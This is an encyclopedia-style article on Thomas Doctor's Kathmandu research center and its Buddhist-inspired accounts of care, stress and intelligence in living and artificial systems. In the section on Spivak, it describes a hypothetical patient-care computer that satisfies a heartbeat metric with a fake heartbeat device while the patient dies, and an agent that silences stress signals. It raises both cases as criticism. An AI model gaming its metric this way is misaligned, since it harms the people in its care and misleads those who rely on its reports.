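# Thomas Doctor and the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves

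## How the center was founded, 2020 to 2022

The Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS) is a small research group in Kathmandu, Nepal, that combines Buddhist philosophy with artificial intelligence and biology. Thomas Doctor, a scholar and translator of Buddhist texts, has directed it since its first grant began in March 2020. It is based at Rangjung Yeshe Institute (RYI), a school of Buddhist studies inside a Tibetan Buddhist monastery, though most of its early members worked in Japan, Canada and the United States. They set out to ask what Buddhist accounts of the mind, in which there is no lasting self, could contribute to understanding and designing intelligent machines, and what Buddhists could learn from such machines.

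### Doctor's path to the project

Doctor's formal training was in Buddhist and Tibetan studies, not computing. He began studying Buddhist philosophy in the late 1980s at Ka-Nying Shedrub Ling, the monastery that houses Rangjung Yeshe Institute, and he still translates for its lamas and scholars. He holds two degrees in Tibetan Studies from the University of Copenhagen and a doctorate in Buddhist Studies from the University of Lausanne, according to the institute's *Welcome Dr. Thomas Doctor as the New Principal*.

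Much of Doctor's scholarly work concerns Madhyamaka, the "Middle Way" school of philosophy that goes back to the Indian thinker Nāgārjuna. The school belongs to Mahāyāna, the "Great Vehicle", the branch of Buddhism that prevails in Tibet and East Asia. YHouse, a New York research group that once listed Doctor among its researchers, credits him with translating two Tibetan commentaries into English: Ju Mipham's *Speech of Delight*, on a work by the eighth-century philosopher Śāntarakṣita, and Mabja Jangchub Tsöndrü's *Ornament of Reason*, on Nāgārjuna's main treatise. Doctor has also written a monograph on Mabja. In the Madhyamaka classics, writers closely analyze one thing after another that might seem real and independent, and argue that it is not.

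Doctor had been involved with RYI for two decades before CSAS began. The Tibetan teacher Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche founded the school in 1997, and at first its program ran only four months a year. In 2001 it signed an agreement with Kathmandu University and became the seat of the university's Centre for Buddhist Studies, which now offers degrees up to the doctorate. In a 2024 interview for Buddhistdoor Global's *Rangjung Yeshe Institute and the Future of Buddhist Studies*, Doctor recalled doing the legwork for that agreement "together with an old monk who knew everybody". He was an associate professor at RYI when CSAS began. He became principal of the Centre for Buddhist Studies at the start of 2024 and is now a professor, according to *Thomas H. Doctor*, a biography published by 84000, a translation project he also works for.

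### No-self, emptiness and the Bodhisattva

The center takes its name, and most of its ideas, from the Buddhist teaching of no-self. Buddhist philosophers accept that people exist in the everyday sense, but hold that anyone who looks for a single, enduring self in control of body and mind will not find one. In a traditional illustration, the monk Nāgasena questions a king about his chariot. Neither the wheels, the axle nor the frame is the chariot, yet no chariot remains once the parts are gone. "Chariot" is a handy name for parts in working order, just as "I" is for a stream of bodily and mental processes. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) first set out the group's model of intelligence in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, where they apply the parable to living organisms, which they describe as processes that keep themselves going.

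The idea of emptiness (Sanskrit *śūnyatā*) extends the same analysis from persons to everything else. Calling a thing empty means that it exists only in dependence on other things and has no essence of its own. Nāgārjuna argues for this using the example of walking. If the walker and the walking were the same, an agent would be identical with its action, which is absurd. If they were separate, there could be a walker who does not walk and a walk that nobody takes. Since both options fail, neither the walker nor the walking can exist independently. Doctor and his co-authors write that object, agent and action are neither distinct nor identical, and so are like the mirages and dream images of traditional Buddhist writing, which do appear but are not what they seem.

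The ideal figure of Mahāyāna Buddhism is the Bodhisattva, someone who has vowed to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. Doctor and colleagues describe this figure as having two inseparable drives, care for beings and insight into how things are. On the traditional account, insight widens care. Ordinary people take their own selves to be real, so it seems to them that their own selves deserve special attention. The Bodhisattva sees that this self is not real. Apparent people then come back into view, but none of them has a privileged place, and the concern that used to go to one person goes to all of them with the same force.

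If there are no real individuals, it is unclear whose suffering the Bodhisattva relieves, and the absence of selves might just as well be a reason to care about nobody. Doctor and his co-authors acknowledge that the possibility of genuine care in a world without real individuals is a standing problem in Buddhist philosophy. They reply that people already act to relieve their own distress, although the self that will benefit is impermanent and, strictly speaking, a construction. People construct the selves of others with the same mental machinery, so whatever moves them to act for themselves can extend to others. This works well enough as a defense, since looking after a neighbor is no more foolish than looking after oneself if both selves are unreal. It does not establish the stronger traditional claim that the insight tends to make those who have it kinder, which is a claim about how minds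 behave and cannot be settled by argument alone.

This explains the word "apparent" in the center's name. In *What Buddhism Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the center's funder, Doctor and Linkenhoker (2023) describe a world that has no selves but does have appearances of them. (They call the group the "Center for the Study of Apparent Thought" and note that it is also known as the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves.) In the group's usage, an apparent self is a model that a system builds of itself or somebody else. Such models can be studied whether or not anything lasting lies behind them, and in principle it makes no difference whether a person or a machine builds them.

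### The first grant and the promised handbook

Doctor gave his own reasons for turning to machines in *True Love for the Artificial?* (Doctor 2020), an article for the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics* in December 2020, nine months into the project. He asks which moral and epistemic attitudes people should take toward virtual beings, and he argues that Buddhism can help because it has never needed real subjects. Artificial intelligence and virtual reality suggest minds that are unreal and worlds that are mere appearance, which most people find unsettling. Buddhists have long described everyone's mind and world in such terms, while maintaining that illusion is compatible with universal care, and even entails it. Doctor proposed testing whether those old claims have practical relevance in the new setting. The article, whose subtitle includes the phrase "Bodhisattva relations with machines," is about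 how people should relate to machines. The group took up the further question of how to build a machine along Bodhisattva lines in its 2022 paper.

The money came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Its grant record, *Where Selves Are Mere Appearance*, lists grant number 0470, for $233,496, from March 1, 2020 to August 1, 2022, with Doctor as director and the Rangjung Yeshe Institute Foundation as the recipient. In its announcement, RYI named only "the Templeton Foundation", which many readers would take to mean the John Templeton Foundation, a separate charity. The grant came to about $8,000 a month, enough for part-time work by a few people and some meetings, but far less than a laboratory costs.

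In return the center promised a "translational" handbook that would pair key Buddhist concepts with practical problems in AI, including moral decisions, unexpected consequences and human flourishing. The project's full title includes the phrase "translation of being, agency, and ethics", which suits a director who had spent his career translating. The group would then communicate and test the resulting model through workshops and publications. Engineers who try out a concept in a one-day workshop can report whether they understood it and whether it changed how they approached a problem, but they cannot show that it is true of intelligence in general or that a system built on it would behave better than another.

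Templeton World Charity Foundation made the award as part of its work on diverse intelligences, the study of problem-solving in any kind of system, from cells and animals to machines and mixtures of these. The foundation's *Transcript of the "Stories of Impact" podcast episode* introduces the field with questions such as whether a dolphin is smarter than a chimp and whether honeybees can learn faster than rats. Such comparisons are hard because most definitions of intelligence were developed around one type of subject, usually humans or a few laboratory animals. Doctor and colleagues point out that even a dog and an octopus are hard to compare because they live in such different surroundings. Engineered creatures are harder still. Someone who meets an unfamiliar fish can expect it to act like a fish, but has no such guide for a hybrot, a robot controlled by living brain tissue, or a xenobot,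 a tiny organism that biologists assemble from frog skin cells. Researchers therefore look for a property that all intelligent systems share, whatever their material or origin. A Buddhist scholar could see a use for his tradition here, because the Bodhisattva's vow covers all sentient beings, whatever their species, and the teaching of no-self removes the assumption that a mind must have a fixed owner with fixed boundaries.

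### The founding team

Rangjung Yeshe Institute introduced the four-person research team in the autumn of 2020, in *New partnership with the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves*. Besides Doctor, the team included Bill Duane as strategy and implementation lead. Duane had been an engineering executive at Google, where he ran the teams behind the infrastructure for web search, and had then become curious about burnout and started a second career there as "Superintendent of Well-Being". The two lead research scientists were Elizaveta Solomonova and Olaf Witkowski. Solomonova, a postdoctoral fellow in the Neurophilosophy Lab at McGill University in Montreal, studies dreams, sleep and meditation. Witkowski, research director of Cross Labs, an AI institute in Kyoto, works on artificial life, a field in which researchers simulate or synthesize living systems to understand them.

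PhilPeople's *Olaf Witkowski*, a profile in a directory of philosophers, lists Witkowski as a co-founder of both CSAS and YHouse, a nonprofit institute in New York for the study of awareness, artificial intelligence and complex systems. He was also YHouse's "research architect" and coordinated its program across disciplines, according to YHouse's *Research Architect*. Doctor was a researcher at YHouse. It is reasonable to guess that the two met there and that CSAS grew out of their acquaintance, but the YHouse profiles carry no dates and neither man's entry mentions the other.

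Duane and Solomonova talked about the project in an undated podcast, Be Here Now Network's *Walking Each Other Home with Mirabai Bush*. Duane described much of the work as translation between Buddhism and biology. For example, he compared *duḥkha*, usually translated as "suffering", to biological stress, the state of an organism that lacks what it thinks it needs. He also imagined simulating "toy universes" containing artificial Bodhisattvas, agents whose care could expand without limit, to see what became of them. Solomonova was interested in what such an exercise might reveal about people, since she said Buddhist practitioners are already "trying to redesign our own minds".

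The team's first webinar, "Uncertainty and Universal Flourishing", took place on November 17 and 18, 2020. It was free, lasted ninety minutes each evening, and offered translation into five languages. The organizers started from the idea that the teaching of emptiness seems to take away the sense of stability people need to feel safe, yet also points to an interdependence full of compassion. They saw a similar tension in science and technology, where researchers often assume that things are stable and permanent but keep encountering interdependence in their own work. The program, which did not include biology, was to cover what the absence of essence means for cognitive science, AI and applied technology on the first evening, and to connect emptiness with compassion on the second.

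In a 2023 essay, Doctor and Brie Linkenhoker, founder of the educational media producer Worldview Studio, looked back on the center's aims. They describe the inquiry as using Buddhism to understand AI and AI to understand Buddhism. They think current development largely aims to produce a sense of self in artificial networks. They warn against this because, in Buddhism, the sense of being a single, enduring individual is the root of a great many problems, and they would rather see intelligence grow without it. Their account of current development is doubtful, since developers in 2023 trained AI systems mainly to predict text and to give answers that human raters preferred, and a sense of self was at most a by-product. The essay's practical questions are better founded, such as whether it is defensible to build something that can feel pain or loneliness, and how a dying person should relate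 to a machine responsible for their comfort.

### Levin and the turn to biology

The biologist Michael Levin, now the center's best-known member, was not on the 2020 panel. Levin directs the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University in Massachusetts and studies how cells and tissues process information as they build and repair bodies. By May 2022 he was listed as the fifth and last author on *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, after the four original members. His arrival is consistent with an outside profile, Mandalas' *About Center for the Study of Apparent Selves*, which says the group began with Buddhism and AI and later took in developmental and evolutionary biology. It is unclear who approached whom, since neither the paper nor Levin's biography in Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Panelists for the 12th International Symposium*, from 2024, explains how he joined.

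The same biographies are the best evidence for how the center connects to better-known laboratories. They list Levin as its "Developmental Biology and Regenerative Medicine Lead" and Witkowski as a co-founder and AI lead scientist. These are personal roles, and neither biography mentions an agreement between CSAS and Cross Labs or Levin's laboratory at Tufts, so the links seem to rest entirely on the people who belong to both. Rangjung Yeshe Institute (RYI), by contrast, announced that it had formally agreed to host the center. Duane also has a research fellowship at the university in Kathmandu, which came with his work for the group. Levin's tie was intellectual from the start. The 2022 paper, which appeared eleven weeks before the grant ended, centers on an account of the mind that he had already developed for cells.

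## The 2022 paper on care as the driver of intelligence

Doctor and colleagues published *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* in the journal *Entropy* on May 16, 2022. They argue that a system's intelligence depends on how much it can care about. On this view, the Bodhisattva vow, which extends care to every sentient being, can serve as a design principle for machines as well as people. They also conjecture that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, will require care. They ran no experiment, and the section whose heading begins "Approaching a Mathematical Representation" contains a verbal discussion rather than a worked-out formalism, so their case rests on definitions and examples.

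Doctor is the first author. The pages on no-self and the vow fall within his field, those on biology within Levin's, and those on machine learning within Witkowski's. This suggests that they divided the work by field but does not establish who wrote what. The authors say they gave no discipline's vocabulary priority, so words such as "stress", "care" and "self" have meanings particular to the paper.

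### Stress, care and intelligence

Doctor and colleagues define stress as the gap between a system's current state and its optimal state. They define care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the degree to which a system can identify stress and seek relief from it. A bacterium that needs sugar is under stress in this sense, and it shows a little intelligence when it moves toward some. The definitions require only a control loop, in which a system measures its state, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap, so the bacterium doesn't have to feel anything. The target can change, and the authors also count a mismatch between the goals of a system's parts as stress.

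They also use a more familiar account of intelligence as competence at reaching a goal despite obstacles and changing circumstances. They point out that the goal need not involve movement, since living things solved metabolic problems long before any had a brain or a body to steer. Later they add a rule of thumb that an intelligent system finds simpler solutions than an unintelligent one, such as solutions that use fewer resources.

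Much of the difficulty in the paper comes from using the range of an agent's concern as a measure of its skill, because the two can differ. A devoted but inept charity worker notices a great deal of suffering and tries to relieve it, yet seldom succeeds. A chess program finds excellent moves for one trivial purpose.

### The cognitive light cone

Levin (2019) introduced the measure in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, where he proposed drawing any agent as a region on a graph of space and time, with its here and now at the center. He borrowed the term "light cone" from relativity, where it covers the events that can influence a given event or be influenced by it. An agent's cognitive light cone encloses the conditions that the agent can measure and try to modify, and the cone's size gives the scale of the agent's goals.

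A bacterium manages the sugar concentration around it, with a little memory and foresight. A dog has a larger cone, but it probably cannot care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months. Humans can work toward things that will happen after they die. The method works for any kind of agent, and it replaces the question of whether something is intelligent with the question of how intelligent it is.

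In the 2022 paper, Doctor and colleagues split the cone in two. The physical cone contains the states an agent can reach from its present state and those it could have come from. The care cone contains the states the agent cares about, whether or not it can ever reach them.

They illustrate the difference with chess. The physical cone holds every position that the players can still reach by legal moves. The care cone holds the positions that matter to a player, such as those with a checkmate. Some of these may be out of reach. For example, a player who has lost the queen and both rooks may still dream of a ladder checkmate, in which queens or rooks drive the king to the edge of the board. Reachable positions fall outside the care cone if they lie too many moves ahead for the player to consider. A perfect player who saw every possibility would have a care cone that covered every possible board.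 The authors suggest that a player with an empty care cone might cease to be an agent.

The example makes the two cones easy to tell apart, but it also suggests that ability determines care, not the other way round. The weaker player ignores distant positions because calculating that far is too hard, and a beginner who resolved to care about every possible board would still lose to a grandmaster.

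Chess raises a further problem, because playing strength does not always form a neat ranking. The authors give the example of Mikhail Tal, who won two games and lost nine against Boris Spassky between 1954 and 1965, the years around Tal's world championship, but won five and lost none after 1965, when Spassky was at his peak. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that all intelligences can be compared directly by the scale of their largest goals, since sizes, unlike chess results, always fall into a single order.

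### Cells that share a self

The paper's best evidence that wider concern goes with greater ability comes from cells. Many cells in a body connect through gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. When an injury causes a surge of calcium in one cell, the calcium spreads to its neighbors. Nothing marks which cell the calcium came from, so the group as a whole comes to hold the information. A cell that harms its neighbor also suffers the effects itself within seconds.

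Doctor and colleagues think such cells cooperate because the self that each one serves has grown, not because they have become less selfish. A lone cell works to become two cells. A connected group can build an organ and work toward a target such as the right number of fingers, which no single cell could represent. When the connections fail, cells may return to the concerns of single-celled life and treat the rest of the body as their outside environment, which is how the authors describe cancer.

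A later computer simulation gives this idea some support. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* (2024) compared virtual embryos whose cells could share stress with embryos whose cells could not. Sharing at first enlarged the cells' light cones, measured as the farthest distance a cell could use in setting a target for its next actions.

In both cases, though, cells gain a physical connection along with their wider concern. They receive new information and act together with partners. Someone who takes a vow gains no such connection.

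### The Bodhisattva vow and its rivals

Doctor and colleagues draw the care cones of a tick, a human being and an agent who has taken the Bodhisattva vow. The tick's and the human's cones are both limited, although the human's can be enormous. The authors imagine someone who has explored distant galaxies to prepare for space travel many generations from now, and whose concern still has a limit. By taking the vow, the same person undertakes to help every being, wherever and whenever it lives. This implies understanding the past as well, since skillful help depends on knowing how things came about.

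The authors therefore show care filling the entire diagram and leave the physical cone unchanged. They concede that someone at a vow ceremony is unlikely to notice any change in their boundaries. Still, they consider both parts essential, because the drawing would show an ordinary human if the care cone were limited, and pure perfection outside any context if the physical cone were missing.

An infinite care cone causes problems within the authors' own framework. They write that goals cease to exist when the care cone shrinks to a point or extends infinitely over all possible states. If so, the vow would leave a Bodhisattva without goals, yet they describe the Bodhisattva as endlessly active. They also describe care as a probability distribution over states, but probability can't be spread evenly over an infinite range because the total must be one. A Bodhisattva who cares equally about everyone,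 everywhere and always needs some further rule for deciding whom to help at a given moment. The authors could answer that the physical cone supplies the rule, since people can act only on what is within their reach. That is sensible, but then the choice depends on the finite cone.

Other commitments are as vast as the Bodhisattva's, so the authors have to explain why the Bodhisattva's is better. They first consider a vow to know everything throughout time and space. They rank it lower because care involves trying to change things as well as measure them, whereas the pursuit of knowledge alone includes no drive to change anything and may lapse into passivity. In practice, though, people who pursue knowledge change many things, as when they build telescopes and particle accelerators or train successors.

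In their view, a vow to subjugate everyone for one's own pleasure does no better. One person's wishes for pleasure, wealth and health are limited and much like everyone else's, even if the vow sounds boundless, while a Bodhisattva has to learn the needs of countless different beings. The tyrant's aim is surely duller, as they say, but a dull aim can still take great intelligence to achieve. This tyrant would have to anticipate the plans of everyone who resisted.

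Māra, the demon who tried to distract the Buddha on the eve of his awakening, is the hardest case, because he wants nothing for himself. His will to keep all beings from awakening is as universal as the Bodhisattva's vow, and just as much directed at others. The authors reply tentatively that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, and that preserving a state takes less measurement and modification than endlessly transforming it. This is not obvious, since a jailer who means to prevent every escape has to understand the prisoners about as well as someone who means to free them. The reply also fits poorly with the authors' account of biology, in which the basic form of intelligence is homeostasis, or keeping a state steady in a changing world.

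Māra is also a problem for the design principle. The authors recommend creating only beings with a large, outward-facing capacity for compassion, but a diagram of how far an agent's concern extends would not distinguish such a being from Māra.

### Does a wider commitment make an agent more capable?

Buddhist tradition calls the first expression of universal care "the root of omniscience". Doctor and colleagues ask why a promise to be infinitely good would be connected to knowledge. They answer that the vow makes care limitless and that, "according to the light cone schema, care translates into intelligence".

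That translation works only for the original cone. In Levin's 2019 diagram, an organism with a larger cone could measure and try to modify more of the world, so it was more capable more or less by definition. The new care cone can include states that the agent will never influence, so a vow can make a person's cone infinite in the course of a ceremony. By itself, this makes the person more ambitious but adds no memory, foresight or skill. Yet the authors go back to the older description, in terms of measuring and modifying, when they rank the vow above its rivals.

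A better defense is what the vow leads people to do afterwards. The authors argue that nobody can control their next thought, because to choose it they would first have to think it, and so on without end. People can, however, take up practices that gradually change the kinds of thoughts they tend to have, and a vow commits them to such practices. The vow may also protect them from discouragement. An agent meets harder problems as its concerns grow, so greater intelligence never ends stress (the center later developed this cycle into its stress-care-intelligence, or SCI, loop). Somebody who has gladly accepted an endless task has less reason to give up when the stress continues.

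On this reading, care drives intelligence as ambition drives a student, by keeping the student working on hard problems. This is plausible as psychology, but the student also needs a capacity to learn, and people with selfish ambitions often learn a great deal.

Researchers could test the claim by training two groups of artificial agents with the same design and the same amount of computation. They would reward one group only for meeting its own needs and the other for meeting the needs of others as well, then compare the groups on unfamiliar problems. The authors suggest a looser test, a case study of hybrid chess, in which several people or programs play as one. They think that agents with different stresses might extend their care and play better together. Better play would not prove the claim, though, because the team members might only be pooling their calculations.

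### Do trained systems already care?

Doctor and colleagues find analogues of stress in most existing AI methods. In supervised learning, a program that is learning to tell whether a photograph contains a cat, for example, adjusts itself to reduce a loss function, which measures the distance between its output and the expected answer. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, and the authors equate negative reward with stress. If stress is any gap that a system works to reduce, and care is concern for reducing it, then every trained system, even an email spam filter, seems to care.

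The authors could accept this, since they regard cognition as a continuum, and a spam filter would just have a tiny care cone. But "care" then means little more than having an objective, so engineers who are told that intelligent machines need care learn only that the machines need an objective.

It is also unclear which system does the caring. A loss function guides training, and a finished model that has stopped learning no longer uses it. The authors come close to this point when they observe that many artificial systems depend on people to maintain them, and that it may make sense to consider the human and the machine together. In their account, a person who gives a machine instructions transfers stress to it.

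In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician David Spivak (2026) argues that people care about things and present-day computers do not. To him, caring about something means seeing a possibility for it and remaining faithful to that possibility, even if this requires revising one's goals and measurements. He imagines a computer that has charge of a patient and counts a detected heartbeat as success. It could meet that standard by installing a device that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient would rush to find out what had happened.

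Spivak does not discuss the 2022 paper, but his example applies to one of its proposals. Doctor and colleagues suggest that artificial "Bodhisattva agents" could develop from protocols in which one system signals its stress to another, which then acts to relieve it. An agent that tried to minimize those signals might silence them. To help, it would have to respond to the condition causing the signal. Spivak admits he does not know how to specify what would make a machine want things to go well, and the 2022 paper offers no method either.

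### The hypothesis about advanced AI

Doctor and colleagues hypothesize that care may be necessary for revolutionary advances in cognition, such as those leading to general intelligence or to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). *Human Flourishing through Models of Care and Intelligence*, Templeton World Charity Foundation's summary of the center's 2023–2024 project, puts this more bluntly, reporting that the team argues AI cannot emulate human intelligence without the capacity for care.

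Great skill can go with very narrow concerns, as it did in two Google DeepMind programs that had no goals outside the game of go. Charles Goodman (2020), in *Machine Learning, Plant Learning, and the Destabilization of Buddhist Psychology*, recounts how the first, AlphaGo, beat the go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat the earlier program by a hundred games to none.

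Go is only one game, so these results leave the hypothesis about general intelligence open. Progress in AI since 2022 is more direct evidence, and it appears to count against the hypothesis. By late 2026 AI systems were far more capable and more general than those of May 2022, and their developers had achieved this mainly with more computing power and better training methods, not by giving machines anything like a Bodhisattva's commitment. Spivak denies that computers care, but grants that they can now keep pursuing a goal through setbacks, produce subgoals and test their own outputs.

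In reply, the authors could point out that developers trained chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so other people's satisfaction helped shape these systems. The authors expect intelligence to grow through a similar step, in which sensors that used to track an agent's own state begin to track the states of others. They could also say that the people who use AI supply the care. Spivak compares intelligence to electric current and care to voltage, and he reports that his sessions with language models break down when he stops tending to them, though this is one user's impression.

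Both replies defend the hypothesis by weakening it. If human ratings or an attentive user provide enough care, the vow is unnecessary, because developers have had those all along. If something like the vow is required, AI has still advanced a long way without it. The authors can still hold that superintelligence will require the vow, but every advance that developers make by other means weakens the case for that.

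### Intelligence without feeling

Before the 2022 paper appeared, Goodman, a scholar of Buddhist ethics at Binghamton University, had raised a different difficulty. He was concerned that intelligence and consciousness might not always occur together. He argued that animals learn through pleasure and pain, so a living thing that learns probably feels something, or at least has states that play a similar role. He considered an experiment in which the biologist Monica Gagliano and her team exposed pea seedlings to a fan and a light in a Y-shaped maze. When the two had always come from the same branch, 62 percent of the seedlings later grew toward the fan. When they had come from opposite branches, 69 percent grew away from it. If such results hold up, he thinks, Buddhists may have to reconsider their traditional view that plants are not sentient.

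The inference from learning to feeling is weaker for machines. Buddhists traditionally analyze a person into five aggregates, which include conceptions (*saṃjñā*) and feeling-tones (*vedanā*), the pleasant or painful quality of experience. Goodman grants that some machine-learning systems have conceptions, because they form their own categories. But they may have no feeling-tones, since a reinforcement signal can work without anyone feeling it. He knows of no Buddhist text that mentions even the possibility of a series of mental events with conceptions but no feelings.

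If he is right, stress in the 2022 paper's sense is a poor guide to suffering, since a machine can reduce its loss without relieving anyone's pain. The consequences for ethics are more serious. Doctor and colleagues ask readers to imagine a spouse who receives one artificial organ after another and finally an artificial brain that works just as well. No single operation seems to turn the spouse into a mere robot, so they conclude that neither what a being is made of nor how it came to exist can determine what people owe it. They propose basing these obligations on how much the being cares, or could come to care, for those around it.

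By that standard, an unfeeling machine with vast concerns would have a stronger moral claim on people than a frightened animal that cares about little beyond its own survival, even though nothing could hurt the machine. A Bodhisattva vows to help all sentient beings, including those that care for nobody. The traditional test of sentience is hard to apply, but it fits that vow better than the proposed test of care.

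Goodman thinks the possibility of unfeeling intelligence also makes the risk of human extinction from AI more terrible. People might come to terms with successors they could regard as their children, but not with a world in which nobody experiences anything. He considers a Buddhist remedy based on the Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa (1357–1419), who traced selfishness and suffering to the mistaken belief that one's sense of self refers to something that exists independently. Engineers might therefore build a machine that has a model of itself but knows that the model is only a useful construction, so that it would be free of self-grasping from the start. Goodman has little confidence that this would work, because even if Tsongkhapa was right about humans, other kinds of intelligence may be different.

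## Workshops and a second model, 2022 to 2024

Six months after the 2022 paper appeared, the center took its model to a workshop in Nepal. A second grant paid for it, worth $100,000 and running from August 22, 2022 to August 14, 2023, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Care as the Driver of Intelligence*. Doctor, again the director, planned to bring together specialists in biology, medicine, psychology, Buddhism and the information sciences to discuss how a Bodhisattva's commitment to all beings might apply to living, artificial and hybrid intelligences. They would also describe and criticize the center's models. The foundation timed the workshop to coincide with its *First Annual Global Scientific Conference on Human Flourishing* (2022), a free online event on November 29 and 30.

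The grant summary includes the sentence "To be intelligent is to care", which goes further than the 2022 paper. If intelligence and care are the same thing, care cannot also drive intelligence. The paper at least defined the two separately, so one could ask whether more of one leads to more of the other.

### *Insights* and the promised handbook

The workshop's clearest public result is *Insights*, a collection of short essays in English and Tibetan that explain scientific discoveries to religious leaders in plain language. The center's scholars and Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche began it at a 2022 workshop in Nepal, according to Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS), Announcement of First Publication*. That was almost certainly this workshop. The announcement is undated, but it calls Doctor the institute's principal, so it must come from 2024 or later. It lists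 artificial minds, diverse intelligence and the merging of technology with biology as subjects, but no individual essays or contributors. The institute calls the collection a "living compendium" and invites scholars to add to it.

*Insights* does not fulfil the 2020 promise of a handbook. The handbook was meant to bring Buddhist ideas to engineers, whereas *Insights* mainly explains science to Buddhist teachers. That is useful, and perhaps better suited to a group that includes experienced translators to and from Tibetan, but it would not much help an engineer who has to program a moral decision.

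Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche's advice about AI is simpler than the center's model. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche*, he suggests that a kind intelligence, human or artificial, is what helps everyone, and that AI is more likely to do good if people put kindness first and act humbly. People could follow this advice even if care did not make machines more capable.

### "Building Bodhisattvas"

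Cross Labs and CSAS also held "Building Bodhisattvas: A Workshop". The *Presentations* page of Michael Levin's website lists a 68-minute recording of it, dated May 9, 2023, among his interviews and talks, so Levin was presumably one of the speakers.

A member of the center reused the title *Building Bodhisattvas* for a feature in the magazine Buddhistdoor Global ahead of a conference in Taipei in June 2024. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue goals that accord with human values, but the author objects that humanity has no coherent set of values and that even individuals struggle to say consistently what they want. A Bodhisattva-like AI would instead work for the flourishing of all beings, without giving ultimate priority to anyone, and keep extending its knowledge to do so.

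This does not solve the problem, because relief for one person is often stress for another, as when a town needs a reservoir and the farmers upstream want to keep their valley. To choose between them, a system would need priorities, which would again depend on somebody's values. The author considers the Bodhisattva ideal universal rather than specifically Buddhist, but people who think they owe more to their own children than to strangers would disagree.

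### The stress-care-intelligence loop

The center published its second model online in the journal *BioSystems* on June 30, 2023, with the same five authors as in 2022 but Witkowski now listed first. *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023) proposes the stress-care-intelligence (SCI) loop as a description of any agent, whether living, technological or a mixture. The three terms mean much the same as before, but they now form a cycle. A light cone shows how far an agent's concern reaches, and the loop describes how that reach can change.

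An agent first perceives a mismatch, or stress. Care moves it to respond, and intelligence enables it to find a response that works. The response changes the situation, and the agent then perceives a new mismatch. Suppose a woman moves to a country whose language she doesn't speak. She cannot read a letter from her landlord (stress), wants to deal with it (care), and works out an answer with a dictionary (intelligence). Soon she understands half of what her neighbors say and starts to notice what she still misses, which is a new stress.

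According to the Buddhistdoor Global feature, an agent that seeks out stress becomes more intelligent, one that only maintains the status quo stays at the same level, and one that avoids stress becomes less intelligent. This fits many people's experience of learning but is doubtful as a general law. A mouse that learns to keep away from owls, for example, avoids stress and becomes more intelligent. The center could answer that the mouse first had to take an interest in where owls hunt. The feature's author also writes that ignoring stress is a form of caring about it. This makes the model very hard to test, because no behavior could then show that an agent lacks care.

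The loop does not need a permanent self to own it. The paper describes SCI loops as individuals "only by virtue of their dynamics". On a hospital ward, for example, the night nurse notices a patient's rising fever, gives a drug and asks the day nurse to check again at eight. By the following evening, nobody who started the treatment is in the building, but the same concern still guides it. The loop is that continuing activity, and no single nurse is essential to it. Loops can also merge, as when two wards pool their staff, or split, as when someone wants both to sleep and to finish a novel.

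It is harder to say where one loop ends and the next begins. Ty Sullberg, a systems designer who draws on the center's 2022 paper, addresses this in *Engineering Compassion* (2026). He regards the boundary around an agent as a line that people draw to make a system manageable, and compares this to the Buddhist idea of emptiness. The comparison suits the center's philosophy but complicates its ethics, because a rule about how to treat agents is hard to apply if the number of agents depends on who draws the boundaries.

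The loop is also in tension with the ideal it is supposed to explain. A Bodhisattva aims at omniscience free of stress, but in the loop stress prompts intelligence, so a fully awakened being would seem to have nothing left to prompt its own. The natural reply is that other beings' stress remains. Sullberg adds that a compassionate system should register that stress and act on it without making its own stability depend on relieving it. This is sensible, but such a system would be quite unlike the cells in the 2022 paper, which help their neighbors because they cannot tell their neighbors' stress from their own.

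### What the loop owes to autopoiesis

The title of the 2023 paper refers to autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s to explain what makes something alive. A cell's chemistry, for example, makes the membrane that holds it together. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel cites a definition that requires a system to continually regenerate its own material components and actively maintain a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Witkowski and his co-authors approach the idea through the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who wrote about *poiesis*, Greek for "bringing forth", and through the enactivists, who hold that organisms make sense of their world by acting in it.

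Following autopoiesis, the SCI loop describes a circular process and locates an individual in that process rather than in its material. A cell replaces its molecules and remains the same cell, much as the ward replaces its nurses. But the loop leaves out the most demanding requirement of autopoiesis, that a system make its own parts. An SCI loop only has to respond to a mismatch, which a thermostat can do even though it cannot make its own parts.

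Scholars disagree about whether technology can be autopoietic. *Entangled Autopoiesis* contrasts living systems, which keep reproducing the parts that define them, with machines that work from someone else's blueprint. Schwitzgebel thinks standard AI systems might be autopoietic. He starts with a hypothetical solar-powered robot that moves toward light when its charge is low, and so acts to keep itself running. Recharging alone would not be enough, since the robot would also have to renew its parts.

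The 2023 paper's claim is easier to defend because it concerns loops in which people and technology are intertwined. Engineers use computers to design the chips for the next computers, so people and machines together renew the machinery. But this makes the combination self-producing, and the machine might be only one of its parts.

### How stress passes between a person and a machine

The authors connect human and technological loops through what they call "stress-transfers". For example, a driver is afraid of missing her flight and doesn't know the way. When she enters the airport into a navigation app, the app has its own mismatch to reduce, between the car's position and the destination. A road ahead closes, and the app computes a new route. This passes part of the problem back to the driver, who now has to cross two lanes of traffic to turn left. Then her phone shows a low-battery warning,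 and she plugs it in. In the paper's terms, driver and phone have passed stress back and forth and relieved it together, so they can count as a single loop during the journey.

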